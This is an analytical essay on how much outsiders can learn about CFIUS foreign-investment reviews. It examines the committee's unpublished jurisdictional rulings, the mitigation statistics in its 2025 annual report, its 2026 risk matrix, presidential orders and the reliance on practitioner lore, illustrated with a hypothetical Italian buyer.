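Before CFIUS assesses any risk, it must decide whether a deal is a "covered transaction", meaning one it has the power to review. Security Debrief proposed in 2013 that the committee publish redacted versions of these rulings and keep its security judgments secret. Heifetz, a lawyer who practices before CFIUS, and Grotto, a Stanford researcher and former White House official, revived the idea in October 2025.

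Whether CFIUS has jurisdiction over a deal is often a difficult question because foreign "control" does not require a majority of the shares. The regulations define control as the power to decide important matters affecting a company, by almost any means. In one official example, a foreign fund gains control of an American company by buying 7% of its voting shares along with the right to terminate its significant contracts. Readers must guess whether the fund would have control if it could only veto new contracts, or if it held 12% of the shares and two of seven board seats. Since 2018 CFIUS has also had jurisdiction over some investments that do not give the investor control, so for certain technology companies the question may be whether the investor gets access to confidential technical information.

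According to Security Debrief, government lawyers consult a database of earlier jurisdictional decisions to treat like cases alike. Heifetz and Grotto describe these analyses as "persuasive precedent" within CFIUS, meaning that officials consider them but are not bound by them. Companies and their lawyers have only the examples in the regulations and what they remember from their own cases.

Heifetz and Grotto want CFIUS to publish its analyses with names removed, or at least those that resolve an ambiguity. They argue that this would cut costs for thousands of deals a year, most of which never reach the committee. They suspect that companies spend more in total on deciding whether to file than on the reviews themselves. They drew on consultations with dozens of lawyers but give no measured costs, so the size of the saving is uncertain.

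Most of the arguments for silence have less force for rulings on control, which depend on shares, votes and contract terms and involve little or no intelligence. CFIUS also cannot easily object that every case is unique, because its own staff rely on earlier ones. Identification is less of a problem than with the chemical plant, but Security Debrief is too confident in treating it as no problem. Listed companies often disclose large shareholders and board appointments, so a reader might match an unusual combination to a real deal and learn that the parties had filed. To reduce this risk, CFIUS could round the numbers, combine similar cases or wait several years before publishing.

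Section 721(c) remains an obstacle because the 12% stake is information from a filing. CFIUS could avoid most of the legal risk by turning its rulings into invented examples like those already in the regulations, though the examples would omit some detail. An antitrust law is a partial parallel. Its ban on publishing merger filings, quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *Confidentiality of HSR Submissions*, uses almost the same words as section 721(c). The Federal Trade Commission still publishes formal interpretations of that law, such as *Formal Interpretation No. 10*.

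The harder objection to publishing decisions is that clear rulings would help investors stay just outside the committee's reach. Sometimes that would be harmless or even welcome, because an investor who gives up a veto to avoid review also gives up some ability to do damage. But some investors now file because they are unsure whether they have to, and CFIUS would stop hearing from them. Security Debrief argues that this would save the committee time it now spends on cases that turn out to be outside its powers. CFIUS might reasonably see it as a loss if those filings sometimes alert it to a risky investor. Only CFIUS could tell, from its own records, how often that happens.

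The proposal would also solve only part of Marchetti's problem. Marchetti might learn from published rulings whether CFIUS could intervene in its purchase of a minority stake in an American sensor maker. But CFIUS would obviously have jurisdiction if Marchetti bought the whole company, and the rulings would not show what conditions to expect.

CFIUS has so far preferred to give guidance privately. Debevoise's *CFIUS Modernization* (2026) lists four initiatives, including a new consultation before filing, but none involves publishing rulings. The law firm cautions that the practical effect of many of the changes is uncertain. Marchetti might use a consultation to ask about its minority stake. CFIUS treats what companies submit in these consultations as confidential, so the next bidder with the same question would have to ask it separately.

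## What can an outsider learn from what is published?

Marchetti can still read a fair amount about CFIUS before it bids for another American sensor maker. The committee reports to Congress every year and publishes a public version of the report. It also issues general guidance, most recently the risk matrix of July 2026. The President's orders are public, and so are some facts about the penalties that CFIUS imposes. These sources don't explain why the committee cleared a particular deal, but they show how cases usually proceed and, if read with care, roughly how often CFIUS demands conditions.

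### What the annual report must contain

Section 721 requires a classified and a public version of the annual report. The public version starts by reprinting the legal requirements, the first of which is a list of all notices filed and all reviews and investigations completed during the year. The list must give each case's outcome, basic information about the parties, the American company's line of business, and any withdrawal. Marchetti would learn from such an entry for Cedar Fork that CFIUS had cleared the sale with a mitigation agreement.

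The public version of CFIUS's annual report to Congress omits the list of parties that filed. CFIUS doesn't explain why, but it interprets section 721(c) as forbidding it to reveal who has filed. Congress presumably receives the list in the classified version, along with any recommendation that the President block a deal.

The law separately specifies what the public version must include, and nearly all of it concerns the number of filings and how quickly officials handle them. CFIUS must publish the number of notices and declarations, the number it rejected, the number that companies withdrew and refiled, and the average time officials took to comment on filings and accept them. If either average for notices exceeds ten business days, the committee must explain the delay. None of the required items concerns mitigation agreements or the reasons for an outcome. CFIUS publishes some figures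 on mitigation anyway, so it can evidently publish more than the law requires.

The report also comes out late. The one for 2025 came out on August 7, 2026, about a year and a half after any deal cleared in January 2025.

### The report for 2025

CFIUS handled 347 filings in 2025, of which 140 were declarations. The committee cleared 92 of the declarations, requested a full notice in 36 cases, and told the parties in 11 cases that it could not conclude action. The parties withdrew the remaining one. The clearance rate for declarations was 66%, down from 78% in 2024. An article in the National Law Review offers two explanations, both consistent with the published figures. Companies may have used declarations for deals that needed a full notice, or CFIUS may have become stricter about what it will clear on the basis of a five-page filing.

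The other 207 filings were notices, and CFIUS opened an investigation into 114 of them. Companies withdrew 61 notices, 58 of them after an investigation had begun, and refiled 51. CFIUS cleared 15 notices with mitigation agreements, and the President issued decisions on two.

CFIUS does not publish the number of notices it cleared without conditions, but a reader can work it out. Subtracting the withdrawn notices, the 15 with mitigation agreements and the two presidential decisions from 207 leaves 129. The three notices CFIUS rejected, for reasons such as missing information, probably need to be subtracted too, which leaves 126. Since 51 of the 207 notices were later replaced by a new filing, only 156 had a final outcome, and about four in five of those were cleared without conditions.

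The figures on timing are harder to use. Notices that closed in the review phase took a median of 45 days, and those that closed in investigation took 91. CFIUS left out the days when the government shutdowns stopped the clock. The figures also appear to cover each notice separately, so a deal that went through two rounds, as Brennvik's did, would look like two shorter cases.

CFIUS also reports that it cleared 67% of all covered transactions within the first 30 days for declarations or the first 45 for notices. It must have divided by a number smaller than the 347 total filings, most likely the number of distinct deals, which it does not publish. At most 185 filings could have qualified (the 92 cleared declarations and the 93 notices that never went to investigation), and that is 53% of 347.

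Outsiders have to estimate that number. The National Law Review article arrives at about 274 distinct deals for 2025 by removing the 36 declarations that led to a request for a notice and the 37 notices that companies refiled within the year. With that total, the 67% figure would be about right. The article describes 274 as broadly in line with the 269 it gives for 2024. But the same subtraction for 2024 yields 277, the figure in Mondaq's *CFIUS Trends, Tactics and Transformations From the 2024 Annual Report*, so whether the number of deals rose or fell slightly depends on which 2024 estimate is used. The method also assumes that every company asked for a notice went on to file one. Squire Patton Boggs' *CFIUS Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2024 Released* points out that CFIUS did not say in its 2024 report how many did.

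### How likely are conditions?

Suppose Marchetti's lawyers want to estimate the chance that CFIUS will demand a mitigation agreement if the company files a notice. The obvious estimate is 15 out of 207, or about 7%, the share CFIUS publishes.

This understates the chance because the 207 are filings, and companies may file the same deal two or three times. The 15 are deals, since CFIUS can clear a deal only once. If Brennvik had filed both its notices in 2025, its purchase would have counted once among the 15 and twice among the 207. Leaving out the 51 notices that companies replaced with new ones gives 15 out of 156, or about 10%.

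Marchetti also needs to consider deals that failed. Companies abandoned seven deals in 2025 over security concerns, and the President prohibited two more. Adding these nine brings the total to 24 of 156 deals, or about 15%, in which security concerns changed the terms or ended the purchase.

| What the calculation covers | Deals or notices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared with mitigation, out of all notices | 15 of 207 | 7% |
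| Any measure or condition, out of all notices | 25 of 207 | 12% |
| Cleared with mitigation, out of notices not refiled | 15 of 156 | 10% |
| Cleared with mitigation, abandoned over security or prohibited, out of notices not refiled | 24 of 156 | 15% |

For a company deciding whether to bid, the last row is the most useful, because losing the deal is worse than accepting conditions. It's still approximate, because it leaves out 14 notices from 2025 that companies didn't refile until 2026, and those cases were probably harder than average. A few deals carried over from 2024 partly make up for this. The numbers are also so small that three more mitigation agreements would have raised the 10% to nearly 12%.

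### Why some summaries report 25

The figure of 25 notices in the table also comes from CFIUS, which reports that it adopted "mitigation measures and conditions" for that many notices, about 12% of the total. A&O Shearman's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes this 12% as the share of notices for which mitigation was required to conclude action. That is a mistake, since CFIUS concluded action on only 15 of them. The breakdown in subsection I-F of the annual report shows what the larger figure includes:

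- 15 notices that CFIUS cleared with mitigation agreements.
- Two deals that the parties abandoned, with an agreement to deal with the remaining risks.
- Five deals that the parties abandoned, on which Treasury set conditions until the abandonment took effect.
- Two deals on which CFIUS imposed temporary measures during its review.
- Two deals that the President prohibited, ordering the buyers to sell.

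These add up to 26. Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026) reaches 25 by leaving out the presidential orders and adding a case from a footnote, in which CFIUS and the parties negotiated temporary measures while CFIUS assessed changes to the deal. But CFIUS's own total for 2024, also 25, included that year's presidential order to sell a property. If CFIUS counted the same way for 2025, one notice probably falls under two headings. For example, the President may have prohibited a deal on which CFIUS had already imposed temporary measures.

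Marchetti doesn't need to settle this, because 25 is the wrong number for estimating the chance of a clearance with conditions. On either count, the cases beyond the 15 involve temporary measures or deals that fell through.

### The fall in mitigation

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024) that the number of CFIUS mitigation agreements had risen roughly fourfold in a decade. CFIUS has since used them less. It cleared 41 of 286 notices with mitigation in 2022 (about 14%) and 35 of 233 in 2023 (about 15%), but only 16 of 209 in 2024 (about 8%) and 15 of 207 in 2025 (about 7%).

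The decline began before President Trump returned to office in 2025, as Dechert notes, so some of the explanations offered for it do not fit its timing. His America First Investment Policy of February 2025 called for an end to open-ended mitigation agreements, and the low figure for 2025 is consistent with that goal. Pillsbury attributes several of the lower mitigation figures for 2025 partly to the government shutdowns, which also came too late to affect 2024.

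The share of notices that CFIUS cleared with mitigation may not really have declined between 2024 and 2025. CFIUS gave it as about 9% in its 2024 report and about 7% in its 2025 report, but most of that drop comes from a change in method. In 2024, CFIUS cleared 16 of 209 notices with mitigation, or 7.7%. The 9% fits only if CFIUS first removed the 31 notices that companies had refiled within the year, which it evidently did not do for 2025. Calculated the same way for both years, the share went from 7.7% to 7.2% of all notices, or from 9.0% to 8.8% with same-year refilings removed. The National Law Review article also mixes methods, comparing 7% of all notices in 2025 with 9.6% of distinct notices in 2024. The 2025 share of distinct notices is also 9.6%.

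The number of clearances with mitigation more than halved from 2023 to 2024, and this drop still needs explaining. Perhaps officials became more willing to clear deals without conditions, or riskier buyers stopped filing. Officials may also have begun refusing deals that they would once have cleared with conditions. Companies abandoned four deals over security concerns in 2024 and seven in 2025, but these numbers are too small to prove much. Marchetti's chances have improved if CFIUS has become more relaxed, but worsened if it has replaced conditions with refusals.

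### Which deals draw conditions?

An average is of little use for judging a company that has a Chinese state-owned partner and wants to buy a military supplier. Marchetti wants to know how CFIUS has treated similar deals, and the annual report comes close to showing this.

CFIUS breaks down its notices by the buyer's home country and by the American company's industry, and one table combines the two. From 2023 to 2025, Italian buyers accounted for 18 notices, 12 of them for manufacturers. Sensor makers like Cedar Fork would probably fall into an industry category for measuring and control instruments, which had 19 notices in those three years. But no table shows outcomes by country or industry. CFIUS cleared 66 notices with mitigation agreements over the same period, and the published figures don't show whether all, some or none of the 19 instrument notices were among them.

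There is a good reason for some of this secrecy. Greek buyers filed only one notice in 2025, so a table of outcomes by country would show anyone who knew of that deal what happened to it. The reason doesn't apply to larger groups. There were 79 notices for manufacturers in 2025, and publishing how many of those deals CFIUS cleared with conditions wouldn't identify anyone. The committee already publishes that figure for all notices combined, so its reading of section 721(c) doesn't prevent it from publishing one for manufacturers.

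Readers can work out one link between country and outcome. Chinese buyers filed the most notices in 2025, with 33, but CFIUS notes that Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada led when each deal is counted only once. Canadian buyers filed only 15 notices, so Chinese buyers can't have had many more than 15 distinct deals. Half or more of their notices were probably refilings of withdrawn deals. Most withdrawals follow a warning from CFIUS that the deal poses a security risk, so Chinese buyers appear to have received such warnings unusually often. Morgan Lewis' *More Filings, Not More Certainty* (2026) warns that the country rankings should be read with care because of repeat filings, and the Mondaq article found the same pattern in 2024.

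That finding is little reassurance to Marchetti, because it doesn't know whether CFIUS would treat it mainly as an Italian company or as the partner of a Chinese one. The tables classify buyers by home country or ultimate ownership, so they would not show a joint venture elsewhere.

The report also gives little information on whether foreign governments are coordinating purchases of American technology companies, a question that Congress requires CFIUS to address every year. The committee counted 166 filings that involved critical technologies in 2025 and sorted them by country. But it states that it cannot meaningfully summarize the intelligence agencies' assessment in an unclassified report.

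### What worries CFIUS and what it demands

Congress also requires "a detailed discussion of all perceived adverse effects" of foreign investment that CFIUS will take into account before its next report. The committee responds by listing characteristics of businesses and buyers that have raised security questions, drawing on its 2008 guidance. Some of them fit Marchetti's planned purchase quite well. CFIUS pays attention to businesses that supply government agencies and to those in sensitive fields with few alternative suppliers. Among buyers, it looks for "significant ties to third parties" who might act against US security, and Marchetti's Chinese partner could be one. It also looks at investors that make several purchases in one sector or supply chain, so Brennvik's second American acquisition may draw more attention than its first.

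The list is less informative about how CFIUS weighs these characteristics, because it includes almost every kind of deal that could plausibly matter, from power generation to health data, and doesn't rank them. The lists in the 2024 and 2025 reports are also nearly identical in wording, and the main addition in 2025 is a paragraph on the America First Investment Policy. A reader could not tell from them that CFIUS had halved its use of mitigation in 2024.

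The section on conditions is more concrete. CFIUS gives 17 examples of measures it adopted in 2025, ranging from keeping certain facilities in the United States to having the government approve a security officer or a board member. CFIUS may also restrict communications between the American company and its new owner, or require the company to discuss with officials any business plans that might affect supply to the government.

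Comparing the lists year by year can show changes in practice. The 2024 list included requirements to report foreign sales of certain products and to notify the government before agreeing to collaborate with people in certain countries. The 2025 list omits both and adds proxy agreements, in which other people vote the foreign owner's shares to limit its influence. But CFIUS presents both lists as examples, so a measure that disappears may still be in use. CFIUS also doesn't indicate how often it used each measure, how long the measures last or what kinds of deal they went with. Marchetti would learn that CFIUS demands supply guarantees, but not that Brennvik had to promise ten years.

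### The risk matrix

The risk matrix tries to connect risks with remedies. The CFIUS document is a table with eight rows, one for each common category of risk:

- **Critical infrastructure:** The buyer could disrupt infrastructure that the business owns, operates or services.
- **Cybersecurity:** The business protects sensitive customers from cyberattacks, or lacks strong safeguards of its own.
- **Information security:** The business holds sensitive operational or technical data.
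- **Personal data security:** The business holds sensitive data about people.
- **Product integrity:** The buyer could lower the quality of products that national security missions need.
- **Proximity concerns:** The business or property is near a US government site.
- **Supply assurance:** The buyer could cut off or change the supply of products or services to the government.
- **Technology transfer:** The buyer could pass on sensitive technology or know-how, including technology with military uses.

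For each category, the table describes the three parts of the committee's legal risk test (threat, vulnerability and consequences) and the purpose of any conditions. An outsider could use it to sort the Cedar Fork case into supply assurance, product integrity and information security.

The column on threat is the least useful. Under supply assurance, for example, a foreign buyer is a threat if it shows "intent and capability to limit or alter existing and/or future supply". This is the legal definition with the word "supply" added. Marchetti can't learn from it what CFIUS would accept as evidence of intent, or whether a Chinese joint venture would count.

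The final column gives 13 sample conditions in a single list beside all eight rows. CFIUS doesn't match them to categories, so a reader cannot tell whether a source code review is a normal response to concerns about proximity or only to those about cybersecurity. One condition relevant to Marchetti is a "prohibition of business ties with foreign actors of concern", which does not appear among the 17 examples in the 2025 annual report. The matrix doesn't define "actors of concern", but Marchetti could reasonably prepare for a demand that it keep its Chinese partner away from the American business or leave the joint venture.

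According to a long disclaimer, CFIUS staff share the document for information only, and it is not a "final position, policy, commitment, or recommendation". The committee does not promise that any sample condition would be enough in a particular case. It may propose materially different terms, or propose none and recommend that the President prohibit the deal. Marchetti could offer every relevant measure in the list and still have no basis for complaint if officials refused.

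Treasury officials presented the matrix as a gain in openness. In U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Unveils Redesigned CFIUS Website*, Assistant Secretary Chris Pilkerton described the new material as including "practical examples of risks and mitigation". Gibson Dunn's *Risky Business* (2026) agrees that the release reflects an effort at transparency, but says the contents are "not novel to CFIUS practitioners" and advises companies to treat the matrix as a starting point, not a checklist. It also warns that companies whose deals resemble the examples will find it harder to justify not filing. The matrix mostly gives newcomers what experienced lawyers already knew, which is a real but modest benefit to a company like Marchetti.

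### How the matrix compares with earlier guidance

The matrix is easier to use than CFIUS's 2008 guidance and does more to link concerns with possible conditions, but it is vaguer about which deals raise concerns. The 2008 document described the kinds of business in past cases, and the considerations that CFIUS draws from it in the annual report also cover the buyer. They include control by a foreign government, a home country with a worrying record on weapons proliferation, and a history of business in sanctioned countries. A buyer will learn more about how it looks to CFIUS from that list than from the threat column of the matrix.

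In Executive Order 14083 of September 2022, President Biden told the committee which risks to emphasize: supply chains, American technological leadership, investment trends across an industry, cybersecurity and sensitive data. The matrix has rows for supply, cybersecurity and data, but none for investment trends. That gap matters to a buyer whose purchase would be harmless alone but would add to a series of foreign purchases in the same industry. CFIUS still cites the order as a guide to its decisions, so a company that read only the matrix would overlook a risk that the committee considers.

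CFIUS has also published enforcement guidelines, which cover what the committee does when companies break the rules, for instance by violating a mitigation agreement. They can help Brennvik understand what might happen if it missed a sensor delivery, but they cannot help Marchetti predict which promises it would have to make.

### Presidential orders and penalties

The four documents describe risks in general terms, while presidential orders name companies. CFIUS doesn't name the companies in its annual report, even when the President has already done so. The report mentions only that two notices filed in 2025 led to orders to sell American businesses. One was Suirui's purchase of Jupiter Systems. The other was very probably HieFo's purchase of semiconductor assets from Emcore. President Trump did not issue that order until January 2026, but CFIUS appears to count orders by the year of the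 filing. The report also mentions a mitigation agreement that followed a new review of a deal filed in 2024 and prohibited in 2025. That deal is almost certainly Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel.

The HieFo order is the most informative of these for Marchetti because the government named its concerns, which were access to Emcore's know-how and the diversion of its chips. These concerns correspond closely to technology transfer and supply assurance, two categories in the matrix that CFIUS published about seven months later. Marchetti can conclude that such concerns may be serious enough for the government to undo a completed purchase.

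It can't tell when they are that serious. The matrix lists conditions for both concerns, including limits on sharing technology and a guarantee of continued supply for a set period. CFIUS may refer a deal to the President when it finds conditions inadequate or inappropriate, so either officials doubted that such measures would work with HieFo or the two sides could not agree on them. The concerns the government named do not show which. Marchetti could learn a good deal from the case about how officials would treat it if they thought no promise could protect know-how of this kind, but little if they just didn't trust HieFo to keep its promises.

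Presidential orders are also an unrepresentative sample. The President made nine decisions on the 2,263 notices filed from 2016 to 2025. Companies that expect a prohibition usually abandon the deal first, as happened seven times in 2025. Dechert points out that both orders for 2025 concerned deals that had already closed, so the buyer could no longer walk away. The public therefore hears mostly about cases in which the parties could not quietly abandon the deal or refused to.

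Penalties are evidence of what can happen after a company has accepted conditions. CFIUS imposed five in 2024, which Debevoise's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report in Context* (2025) called another record year. Four were for breaches of mitigation agreements and one was for a notice containing material misstatements. A&O Shearman gives the amounts for three of the breaches: $60 million, $18 million and $8.5 million. Breaking a mitigation agreement can therefore be expensive, which Marchetti should take into account when it prices a bid. In its annual report, CFIUS doesn't connect the penalties to particular clauses, so outsiders can't tell from them which promises are hardest to keep.

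In 2025 CFIUS reported no penalties. It made two formal findings that companies had not submitted a mandatory filing, and its member agencies visited 40 sites to check compliance with mitigation agreements, down from 79 in 2024. At the end of the year the committee was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions, only eight fewer than a year earlier. Companies may have complied better, or officials may have checked less during the shutdowns. CFIUS acknowledges that many breaches do not lead to a penalty, but it does not publish how many it found.

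## How do companies predict outcomes without precedents?

Marchetti can read the annual report and the risk matrix and still not know whether its Chinese joint venture would ruin a bid for an American sensor maker. Its next step would be to hire a lawyer who has handled many CFIUS cases and remembers their outcomes. Companies mostly have to pay for this unwritten knowledge, called practitioner lore, and they use it to predict CFIUS's decisions as they would use published decisions in other areas of law.

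### How lawyers learn what CFIUS wants

Lawyers' knowledge of CFIUS practice starts with individual cases. After the Cedar Fork review, Brennvik's lawyers know what officials asked, which conditions they first proposed and which clauses the Defense Department was willing to soften. They owe Brennvik confidentiality, so they can't show the agreement to their next client, but they can advise that client to expect a long supply guarantee and to offer one early. A firm that has negotiated dozens of agreements will recognize any wording that agencies reuse, while a newcomer has only the sample conditions in the risk matrix.

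Lawyers also get feedback before they file. The Treasury Department encourages companies to consult officials and submit a draft notice, and officials' comments on the draft show what they think is missing. Companies that file a declaration, the shorter form, may get less of this help. CFIUS states in its instructions for real estate declarations that it will not review drafts.

Former officials know more, because they have heard the agencies argue with each other. They must not disclose what companies filed, but they can use the judgment they formed in government. Northrop (2021) reports in *Seeking CFIUS*, a magazine article about the market for this expertise, that several law firms competed for Aimen Mir, the committee's most senior career official, when he left in 2018. He joined Freshfields. Dan Binstock, a legal recruiter, told her that the market value of CFIUS lawyers had risen by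 50%. This is only a rough guide, because the figure is five years old and Binstock earns his living from such hires. Timothy Keeler, a former Treasury official at the law firm Mayer Brown, said that "everybody" now claims to do CFIUS work. First-time clients can't easily tell which of these lawyers have the experience.

The lore can be specific. Lawyers told Northrop that CFIUS often asks European buyers about their connections to China, and Mir said that "in a way, every case is a China case." According to Heifetz and Grotto, officials fear criticism for approving a deal with any Chinese link, even if the investor merely earns some revenue from sales in China, so they ask for conditions as protection. Marchetti should therefore expect questions about its joint venture and have an offer ready to address them.

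Its lawyers still couldn't say whether that offer would be enough. Jason Chipman, a former Justice Department official at the law firm WilmerHale, told Northrop that companies in a review often don't know why the committee is concerned. If they don't, their lawyers will have only a partial understanding of the case to draw on in the next one.

### How far to trust the lore

Law firms share some of their knowledge for free in memoranda to clients, which they also post online to attract new clients. Their advice tends to create more work for lawyers. Cozen O'Connor's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) recommends that companies document their analysis of jurisdiction and risk in a memorandum when they decide not to file, in case officials ask later. This is sensible, since Chipman has seen CFIUS ask about a seven-year-old deal. But if every company did this, lawyers would write thousands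 of memoranda a year about deals that CFIUS never looks at.

The memoranda also contain mistakes. Holland & Knight's *Key Takeaways From The CFIUS Annual Report For Calendar Year 2025* calls that year's 140 declarations the highest number on record, although companies filed 164 in 2021. Readers can check that figure against the counts CFIUS publishes, but nobody outside the process can check a lawyer's claim about which promises officials accept.

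Practitioners' lore may also exaggerate the danger, because specialists spend most of their time on difficult cases. Clearances with mitigation conditions more than halved in 2024, yet in October 2025 Heifetz and Grotto reported a consensus among practitioners that CFIUS was increasingly imposing conditions to protect itself politically. The practitioners may have had a longer period in mind, and they may be right about officials' motives. But a company that heard only that CFIUS was demanding more conditions would not have known that they had recently become less common.

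Heifetz practices before CFIUS, yet he wants it to publish its jurisdictional rulings, which would let companies answer some questions without paying a lawyer. His complaint about missing precedents is more credible because this proposal runs against his commercial interest. But his evidence comes from lawyers, so it would omit any company that gave up on a foreign investor without consulting a lawyer.

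### Frequent investors and newcomers

A large investment fund that files several times a year already largely knows what CFIUS wants. It has its past questions and answers, ownership charts in the format officials prefer, and certified translations of its governing documents. A first-time filer has no such record and must prepare the charts and translations during the review, when companies generally have only two or three business days to answer follow-up questions.

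In its new filing guidance, CFIUS lists items that it often requests though no regulation requires them. They include the slides that the American company showed the investor, the date of their first contact and which side initiated it, and detailed information about limited partners, the passive investors who supply most of a fund's money. Experienced filers already knew to have these ready.

Outsiders may not learn of a CFIUS practice until some time after it begins. For example, Covington (2023) reported that CFIUS had just confirmed on its website its "recent practice" of requiring details of every foreign investor in a fund, including limited partners, regardless of what the fund had promised them about disclosure. Funds that had recently been through a review would have known this before the announcement, but others might have promised their investors anonymity they couldn't provide.

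Newcomers also pay more relative to the size of their deals, mainly because the cost of legal analysis, unlike filing fees, doesn't fall in proportion to the value of the deal. If Marchetti wanted to put $3 million into a start-up that makes sensors, its lawyers would have to work out whether the start-up has "critical technology", which could make a filing mandatory. According to Heifetz and Grotto, software can fall into that category merely because it uses ordinary encryption supplied by another company. The analysis would cost little next to a $500 million purchase but could be a noticeable part of a $3 million investment. Heifetz and Grotto say that CFIUS reviews can use up a significant share of the capital a start-up raises, though they give no figures.

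Start-ups also have little time, so investors in those with critical technology used to buy a small passive stake at once and receive a board seat later, when CFIUS cleared the deal. In May 2023 CFIUS ended this arrangement for mandatory filings in an answer published on its website. The companies must now file 30 days before the investor gets any shares, even if rights such as a board seat come later. Heifetz and Grotto object that CFIUS changed a settled understanding without the public comment period that a new regulation requires. They argue that the change raised the cost of capital for the companies CFIUS most wants to protect.

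Newcomers can partly make up for their inexperience by hiring experienced advisers, and many don't need much help. A Canadian pension fund buying a chain of gyms, for example, would gain little from a former official's advice. Inexperience mainly hurts small companies with sensitive products and occasional buyers with awkward connections, such as Marchetti. CFIUS's main tables sort filings by the buyer's home country and the American company's industry, not by how often the buyer has filed, so outsiders can't compare how first-time and frequent filers fare.

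### How predictable are the outcomes?

The outcome is usually easy to predict. Over the past five years CFIUS approved more than 90% of the transactions it reviewed, and about 70% in the initial phase, according to the Treasury Department's *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). Lawyers are most useful in the remaining cases and in predicting conditions and delays.

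Declarations offer a better test of prediction. A company that files one is usually betting that CFIUS can clear the deal on a few pages, and CFIUS publishes how often that happens:

| Year | Declarations | Cleared | Full notice requested | Unable to conclude action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 94 | 37% | 28% | 34% |
| 2020 | 126 | 64% | 22% | 13% |
| 2021 | 164 | 73% | 18% | 7% |
| 2022 | 154 | 58% | 32% | 9% |
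| 2023 | 109 | 76% | 18% | 6% |
| 2024 | 116 | 78% | 15% | 6% |
| 2025 | 140 | 66% | 26% | 8% |

The share of declarations that ended without a conclusion fell sharply after 2019. Companies may have learned which deals suit this short form, and officials may have become more willing to decide cases on the basis of one. The comparison is rough, because until 2020 companies could use declarations only for a limited range of deals. The clearance rate has kept fluctuating since. According to the National Law Review's *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report*, practitioners regarded the poor results of 2022 as an aberration, but the 2025 results look more like those of 2022 than those of 2023 and 2024.

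A lawyer who filed declarations every month could have noticed the change during 2025, while a newcomer would have had to wait for the annual report in August 2026. In its filing guidance, CFIUS gives only the average for 2022 to 2024, when it cleared 70% of declarations, and warns against treating past outcomes as an indicator for new filings.

Holland & Knight concludes that many companies that filed declarations in 2025 ended up in a longer, costlier and less certain process than they had probably expected. Some may have expected that this could happen and sensibly filed a declaration anyway, because a declaration can save time on average even though a failed one adds a month. Suppose a company wants safe harbor and will file a notice if its declaration fails. If a notice would take T days, starting with a declaration takes 30 days, plus another T if it fails. If the declaration's chance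 of clearance is p, it saves time on average when p × T is greater than 30. For a simple deal that would clear in 45 days as a notice, p must be above two-thirds. For a deal that would need the full 90 days, p only has to be above one-third.

Companies withdrew about 30% of notices in 2025, up from 23% in 2024, according to Kirkland & Ellis (2026). These withdrawals do not necessarily show that outcomes are unpredictable, because a company may foresee exactly what CFIUS will want and still need more than 90 days to negotiate it. *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reports that some practitioners advise companies to allow five to six months, so their clients at least know to expect a delay.

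Knowing whether companies are surprised requires knowing when officials first tell them about a concern. Heifetz and Grotto propose that Treasury publish this timing every year, along with the number of questions officials ask and the date on which agencies first circulate proposed conditions. If companies usually learn of a concern around day 80, published examples of typical concerns could help them avoid another round of review. If they learn of it on day 20 and spend the rest of the time bargaining, examples would help much less.

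### Does secrecy cause the uncertainty?

None of these figures isolates the effect of secrecy. The confidentiality rule stayed the same from 2019 to 2025 while the clearance rate for declarations moved between 37% and 78%, so the rule can't explain those changes, though it could explain why some companies noticed them later than others.

The reforms of 2007 and 2018 offer little evidence about what confidentiality costs companies, because both strengthened the review and neither made CFIUS start or stop publishing reasons for its decisions. A researcher could run an event study, which measures how far share prices moved on a piece of news beyond what the general market would predict. If shares in sensitive American companies fell when Congress passed a reform, investors presumably expected fewer or lower foreign bids. But the fall would reflect the expected cost of more review, much of which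 would remain if CFIUS explained every decision.

A count of foreign takeovers before and after either law also doesn't isolate the effects of secrecy. Neither does the behavior of investors who keep their stakes below 10% to avoid CFIUS, since they would have the same reason to do so if the committee were fully open. Other costs are more closely tied to secrecy, particularly the money companies spend deciding whether unclear terms such as "control" cover their deal. Published rulings would reduce those costs without changing anyone's powers.

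The July 2026 guidance allows a cleaner test because it changed what CFIUS publishes but not its powers. If the guidance helps, first-time filers should get fewer follow-up questions and have more of their declarations cleared, while results for frequent filers, who already knew most of its contents, should change little. CFIUS has the records to make this comparison. Shutdowns and the other 2026 reforms would make the result harder to interpret, but less so than a new law would.

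### How the committee itself learns

CFIUS officials can look up old cases, but departing officials take some of the committee's knowledge with them, and law firms have paid well for it. The member agencies also faced "considerable staffing shortages" in 2025, according to the annual report. That year Treasury set up an Office of Research and Analysis, staffed by scientists, engineers and data specialists. The office could make technical judgments more consistent, since the same experts might assess several sensor companies.

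Old cases are also an uncertain guide for officials, because the agencies' attitudes have changed. According to Heifetz and Grotto, Treasury, Commerce, State and the Trade Representative's office often used to argue for approving deals, but current and former officials agree that they now do so less. Northrop lists Chinese investments that went ahead but would probably face difficulty today, including a $5.6 billion stake in the bank Morgan Stanley in 2007. A court that abandoned its earlier approach would normally say so in its judgment, whereas companies find out that CFIUS has become stricter through their own cases or from a lawyer who has handled several.

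Inconsistency can continue after clearance. Many mitigation agreements require the company to hire an outside auditor or monitor, and CFIUS generally has to approve a replacement. Heifetz and Grotto argue that this makes it hard to dismiss an auditor who demands too much. They want common professional standards, and they want a deputy secretary at each lead agency to certify that the proposed conditions are necessary and fit the risk. Lawyers are making these complaints on behalf of paying clients, but the complaints suggest that two companies with similar agreements might have quite different obligations in practice.

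Officials who monitor companies learn whether they keep their promises, but not whether the promises were needed. CSIS cites the Government Accountability Office's 2024 finding that monitoring strains the committee's limited staff and its coordination between agencies. A review of whether similar deals received similar conditions would address predictability more directly. Officials could do this themselves by removing the outcomes from a sample of closed cases and asking colleagues from other agencies what they would have decided.

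### A place to ask questions

To make CFIUS easier to approach, Treasury has opened a new portal where companies can ask general questions, discuss a deal or preview a filing. According to Steptoe, a law firm, CFIUS was generally responsive to such approaches before, but lawyers usually made them informally by email. The portal helps companies that didn't know whom to contact or that they were allowed to do so.

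On its consultation page, CFIUS declines to give opinions on whether a deal raises security concerns, falls within its powers or requires a filing. Staff's answers are not binding, and staff may prioritize some requests over others. Steptoe therefore doubts that companies will get firm views on particular deals. Marchetti might learn which documents about its joint venture to include, but probably not whether the venture is disqualifying.

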